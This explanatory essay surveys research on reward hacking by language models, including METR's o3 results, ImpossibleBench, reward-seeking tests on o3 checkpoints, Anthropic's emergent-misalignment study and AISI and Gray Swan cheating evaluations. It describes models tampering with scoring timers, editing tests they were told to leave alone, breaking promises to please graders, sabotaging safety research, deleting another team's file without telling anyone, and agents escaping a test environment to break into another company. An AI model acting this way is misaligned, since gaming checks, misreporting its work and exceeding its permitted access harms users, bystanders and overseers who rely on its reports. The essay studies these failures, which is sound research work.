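The two sides conflict when Shane says that AI solves the wrong problem only because it lacks understanding. Their explanations lead to different predictions about a system that can say exactly what its user wants but was rewarded in training for something slightly different. Shane's explanation implies that the system should do what the user wants, while the safety researchers' explanation implies that it will often do what training rewarded.

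## What models that understand the task do

By 2025, some AI systems could say what their users wanted. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported how often one such system, OpenAI's o3, cheated on two sets of tasks. RE-Bench contains research problems, such as making a training program run faster, and the model can usually see how the scoring works. HCAST is a larger collection of software tasks in which it usually can't. o3 cheated in 39 of 128 RE-Bench runs (about 30%) and 8 of 1,087 HCAST runs (0.7%).

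In some of these runs, o3 tampered with the clock that the scoring program used to measure speed. An evolutionary algorithm might have found the same trick, but METR could ask o3 about it. When researchers asked whether what it had done matched the user's intentions, o3 answered no all ten times.

METR also added reminders to the prompt, in case the model was losing track of the goal as it worked. Joseph Rogero of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, reprints the results in a 2026 survey, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*.

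| What METR added to the prompt | Runs in which the model cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

All the figures are multiples of 5%, so METR may have run each prompt only about 20 times. The difference between 80% and 95% would then be three runs, which could easily be chance. But if o3 had simply forgotten what the user wanted, a reminder should have made a large difference, and none of these did.

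### Tests that contradict the instructions

METR's staff had to judge which runs counted as cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided that problem by giving models programming tasks that nobody can complete honestly. Each task has a written description and a set of tests that the researchers changed to contradict the description. In one illustration, a model has to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but a test requires the function to report that 7 is not prime. The instructions tell the model to put the description first. An honest program therefore fails the tests, so a model's pass rate is the rate at which it cheated.

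Some tasks had a single wrong answer in the tests. In others, the researchers kept the correct test and added a copy with a different answer, so that the same input had to produce, for example, both 4 and 5. They adapted the tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short puzzles, and SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in large software projects. For SWE-bench, they threw out any task where the known correct repair passed the altered tests.

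GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one test expected a wrong answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the puzzles in which one test expected a wrong answer, it passed only 2.9%. Honest confusion may explain part of the difference. In a large project, a model can easily mistake a wrong test for a requirement missing from the description, while a wrong answer to a short puzzle is hard to miss. Confusion does not explain the 54%, though, because a model can pass contradictory tests only by making the program give different answers to the same question or by interfering with the tests.

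The Claude models mostly edited the tests, although their instructions prohibited it. An evolved program once achieved a similar effect by deleting its answer files, but it had been given no instructions and could not have read any.

On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate ranged from 92% to 1%, depending on the wording of the prompt. The loosest prompt told the models to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so a model that chose the tests could be said to have obeyed half of it. Another prompt left out the instruction to pass the tests, and GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest prompt told the models to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, which lowered the rate to 1% for GPT-5 but only to 33% for o3. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, strict wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

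Zhong and colleagues had more success reducing cheating on those tasks when they let the models flag a task for a human and end the run. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The OpenAI models could evidently tell that something was wrong with most of the tasks, and they usually flagged them when they had that option.

Warnings have had mixed results elsewhere too. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports on 22 models that had to break into practice computer systems and find a hidden piece of text. Each model attempted 23 tasks under three prompts. The cheating rate was 33.0% with no warning and 8.5% with the harshest warning, which listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. However, four models cheated more when warned.

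### What training rewards

Language models can still pick up odd habits from a faulty score without any sign of scheming. In early 2026, several versions of ChatGPT started to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. According to Rogero, OpenAI traced this to a reward model meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. It gave higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures, so the language model mentioned more of them, and OpenAI then used some of those answers to train later models. This failure is similar to those in Shane's book, because the score favoured something nobody wanted.

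A model that can reason about its situation could learn to work out what the grader, the program that scores its answers, is checking for, and then supply it. Researchers call this reward-seeking, and it is more general than a learned fondness for goblins. It is hard to detect because a model aiming for a high score behaves the same as one aiming to help the user whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

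In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the grader or users by changing what the models believed each preferred. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook pages in which the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones. They trained a second copy on documents with those preferences swapped. Both kinds of mark work equally well in the programming language Python, so neither copy had a practical reason to choose one. If both copies adopt the grader preference described in their documents, the model is following the grader.

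The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, first tried the method on models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. They then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different stages of its reinforcement learning. These versions had no safety training, so they were not the o3 that the public used. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the invented documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and a fictional European law, training had comparatively little effect on which side the models took.

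The test about quotation marks was harmless, but another was about honesty. The model made an explicit promise and then had to break it to complete a task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by 68 in the late version. The right-hand column is more encouraging, because the late version broke its promise less often than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. But its honesty depended on what it thought would score well, so a developer with an accurate measure might see nothing wrong.

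Højmark and colleagues also found that some versions of o3 wrote out such reasoning. In one case, the user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model noted the conflict and ignored the user's request. The researchers say they picked their most striking transcripts, so this one shows only that the behaviour occurs. The experiments with invented documents are better evidence because they compare the same model under opposite beliefs.

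The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a course project that repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always turn a model into a reward-seeker, though one small replication on a differently trained model doesn't overturn the result for o3.

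### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for working out which traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same total amount of training, more varied tasks will favour strategies that work on all of them, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* had reached a similar hypothesis using a toy model, in which even an AI that very rarely thought about reward at the start ended up doing so most of the time if the training was varied enough.

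An invented example shows the reason. Suppose a narrow habit that pays off in one kind of task starts out 100 times as common as guessing what the grader wants, which pays off in all of them. A strategy that paid off throughout training would double its weight ten times. If the training is split equally between several kinds of task, the narrow habit gets only its share of the doublings:

| Kinds of task | Doublings for the habit | Doublings for guessing | Habit to guessing at the end |
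|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 to 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 3.1 to 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 1 to 2.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 to 5.1 |

With one kind of task, the habit keeps its lead. With ten, guessing wins easily, although the total amount of training is the same.

The weakness in this argument is that trying to do what the user wants is also useful in every kind of task, and it gets as much reward as reward-seeking wherever the grader is accurate. Reward-seeking does better only where the grader is wrong, as when a test accepts a program that doesn't work. Training on varied tasks with accurate graders would favor neither strategy.

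More varied training largely fixed the agent that ran past the coin, but it does not fix reward-seeking in the same way, because the grader decides the reward in every task.

### From cheating to sabotage

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks that had known loopholes and that Anthropic had used in its own training. As they expected, the model learned to exploit the loopholes. It also began to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research, although the tasks had not rewarded any of these behaviors.

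Ordinary safety training, based on people's ratings of chats, fixed the model's behaviour in chats but not in more complex tasks, where it worked as an agent. A company that tested it only in chats would have thought the problem was solved. More varied safety training worked better, and so did preventing the model from cheating.

Their strangest remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model kept cheating, but it mostly didn't develop the worse behaviour. One explanation is that a model rewarded for cheating against instructions learns to be disobedient in general, which doesn't happen when it has permission to cheat. Rogero cautions that nobody understands well why the method works and that later research has found gaps in it.

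The remedy matters for the debate because permission left the loopholes and the rewards unchanged. It changed only whether cheating broke the rules, and the model's later conduct depended on that. If Sims had attached a note to his simulator saying that falling over was fine, his towers would have evolved exactly as before, because the effect requires a system that takes in what people have said about the task.

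Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, and they knew that work that passed the visible tests would be accepted. The cheating rate was 33% when the record was empty and 94% among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. When these agents moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents who had never seen a cheat.

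Most of the agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Vaid changed only the label in these experiments, so the example itself seems to have had much of the effect. A new employee might also conclude from a colleague's accepted shortcut that the boss doesn't mind, but that reasoning wouldn't explain why the agents copied rejected shortcuts.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

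Safety researchers expected models to game their goals more as they became more capable. By 2022, results from Pan's simulations and Gao's reward models had partly supported this view. The evidence from recent models is mixed.

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on their impossible tasks. The exception was the Claude family, in which the newer Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Rogero lists other studies with conflicting results. The coding company Cursor found that newer models usually cheated more, except for OpenAI's. On SpecBench, a test that uses long programming projects, more capable models cheated less. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested the same way.

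The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, in which models must find hidden text by breaking into simulated systems while following set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined tried to cheat at least some of the time, but that cheating did not clearly increase or decrease with ability. AISI explains this by saying that both training methods and capability affect cheating.

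The newest figures come from *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan published in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and the rates vary widely between agents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these tasks, in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent freed up space by deleting a large file that another team was still using, and it finished without telling anyone.

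The test covers 25 such scenarios. The figures for the Claude and Grok models below, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash, also appear in InternetUA's news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
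| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Astra and Fable are among the most capable models in the world, and they cheat far less than most others. This rules out the simplest version of the safety researchers' prediction, that a more capable model will always cheat more. But it doesn't show that greater ability reduces cheating, because the companies differ in many ways besides the ability of their models.

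Suppose company A penalises cheating during training and company B does not. A's two models score 70 and 90 on a test of ability and cheat in 1% and 3% of runs. B's models score 40 and 60 and cheat in 40% and 60%. Across all four, the two most capable models cheat least, but within each company the more capable model cheats more. The overall pattern mostly reflects A's decision to penalise cheating, which a reader can't tell from these figures alone.

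Comparing models from one company only partly isolates the effect of ability. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Google may have changed its training between the two generations. To isolate ability, researchers would have to train models of different sizes in the same way, as Pan's group did with its traffic and epidemic simulations. Companies rarely publish such comparisons for their best models. The o3 experiment comes closest because it followed one model through one training run, but the model's ability and its experience of being graded increased together.

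How often a model cheats may also depend on how hard the task is. A capable model can often finish an ordinary task honestly, so it has less to gain from cheating than a weaker model that gets stuck. Rogero mentions research by Kunvar Thaman in which some models that behaved well on standard tasks started cheating on harder versions. A low cheating rate on ordinary tasks is therefore good news for people who use the model for those tasks, but weaker evidence about what it will do when it can't succeed honestly. Capable models may have looked worse on impossible tasks because their ability couldn't help them finish those tasks honestly.

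Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. Højmark and colleagues trained beliefs into their models partly because a capable model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may suspect a test and choose the answer that looks good. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but a model might still recognise the kind of situation. Nobody has shown that recognising tests explains Astra's score.

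AISI points out that even a constant rate of cheating could do more damage as models improve, because a more capable model has more harmful ways to cheat. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents harmed another company while they were still being tested, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had expected a literal-minded system to fail in some minor way long before it could do anything serious.

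### Bad judgement and misplaced persistence

Some of what researchers call cheating may be a reasonable reading of vague instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Minh Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra had to play chess against a strong program. The prompt said that the test was of "your ability". Astra secretly used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. When Hoang added that "ability" meant what the model could work out for itself, Astra used the engine in none of the five games and lost them all. Changing "your ability" to "your own reasoning" was nearly as effective, and Astra used the engine in one of ten games.

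An AI trained to use tools might well treat a chess engine as part of its ability. Hoang argues that failing to guess an unstated rule is different from breaking a rule one has understood, and the experiment supports this. But Hoang had tried 41 versions of the prompt to find the best few. A commenter, Brendan Long, compared this to Yudkowsky's story about wishes and objected that users need to know before they ask that the model will do what they mean. A user can reword the prompt and try again after a chess game, but not after an agent has deleted a team's file.

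When asked about their cheating in AISI's tests, models described it as wrong less than half the time, and AISI thinks some of them may really have believed it was allowed. This result is less clear than METR's ten answers out of ten. A model's account of its own conduct is weak evidence either way, since training may have taught it what a good answer sounds like.

It is harder to blame misunderstanding when what a model wrote during the task shows that it had considered the rules. AISI found cases in which a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions before carrying them out, and Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. AISI doesn't say such cases are typical, and the models often wrote nothing about the cheating.

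A model might also break a rule because it is too persistent in trying to finish a task. In one of AISI's tests, a set-up mistake had made the task impossible, and the model kept trying, even using an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. It did no damage but set off a security alert. Users report similar behaviour. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. The language model labelled 43.4% of them overeagerness and only 6.0% reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints, and like other collections of failures, this one probably misses most of the cheating that looked like success. Still, it suggests that agents often annoy users by doing too much.

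Overeagerness would explain why GPT-5 cheated less when it could hand a task to a human. It is a milder explanation than a hidden wish for reward, and probably the right one in many cases. But it does little to support the view that models cheat because they don't understand the request. A person who breaks into an office to finish a report on time knows what the report is for. If developers reward models for finishing tasks and seldom penalise them for how they did it, training will produce overeagerness, just as Sims's formula produced towers.

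Bad judgement alone should also produce both errors that raise a model's score and errors that lower it. A confused model would sometimes break a rule in a way that lowered its score, or pass up an easy point because it wrongly thought the point was forbidden. Models do make such errors, but they can't explain the o3 experiment, in which the late version usually broke or usually kept its promise depending on what it believed the grader rewarded.
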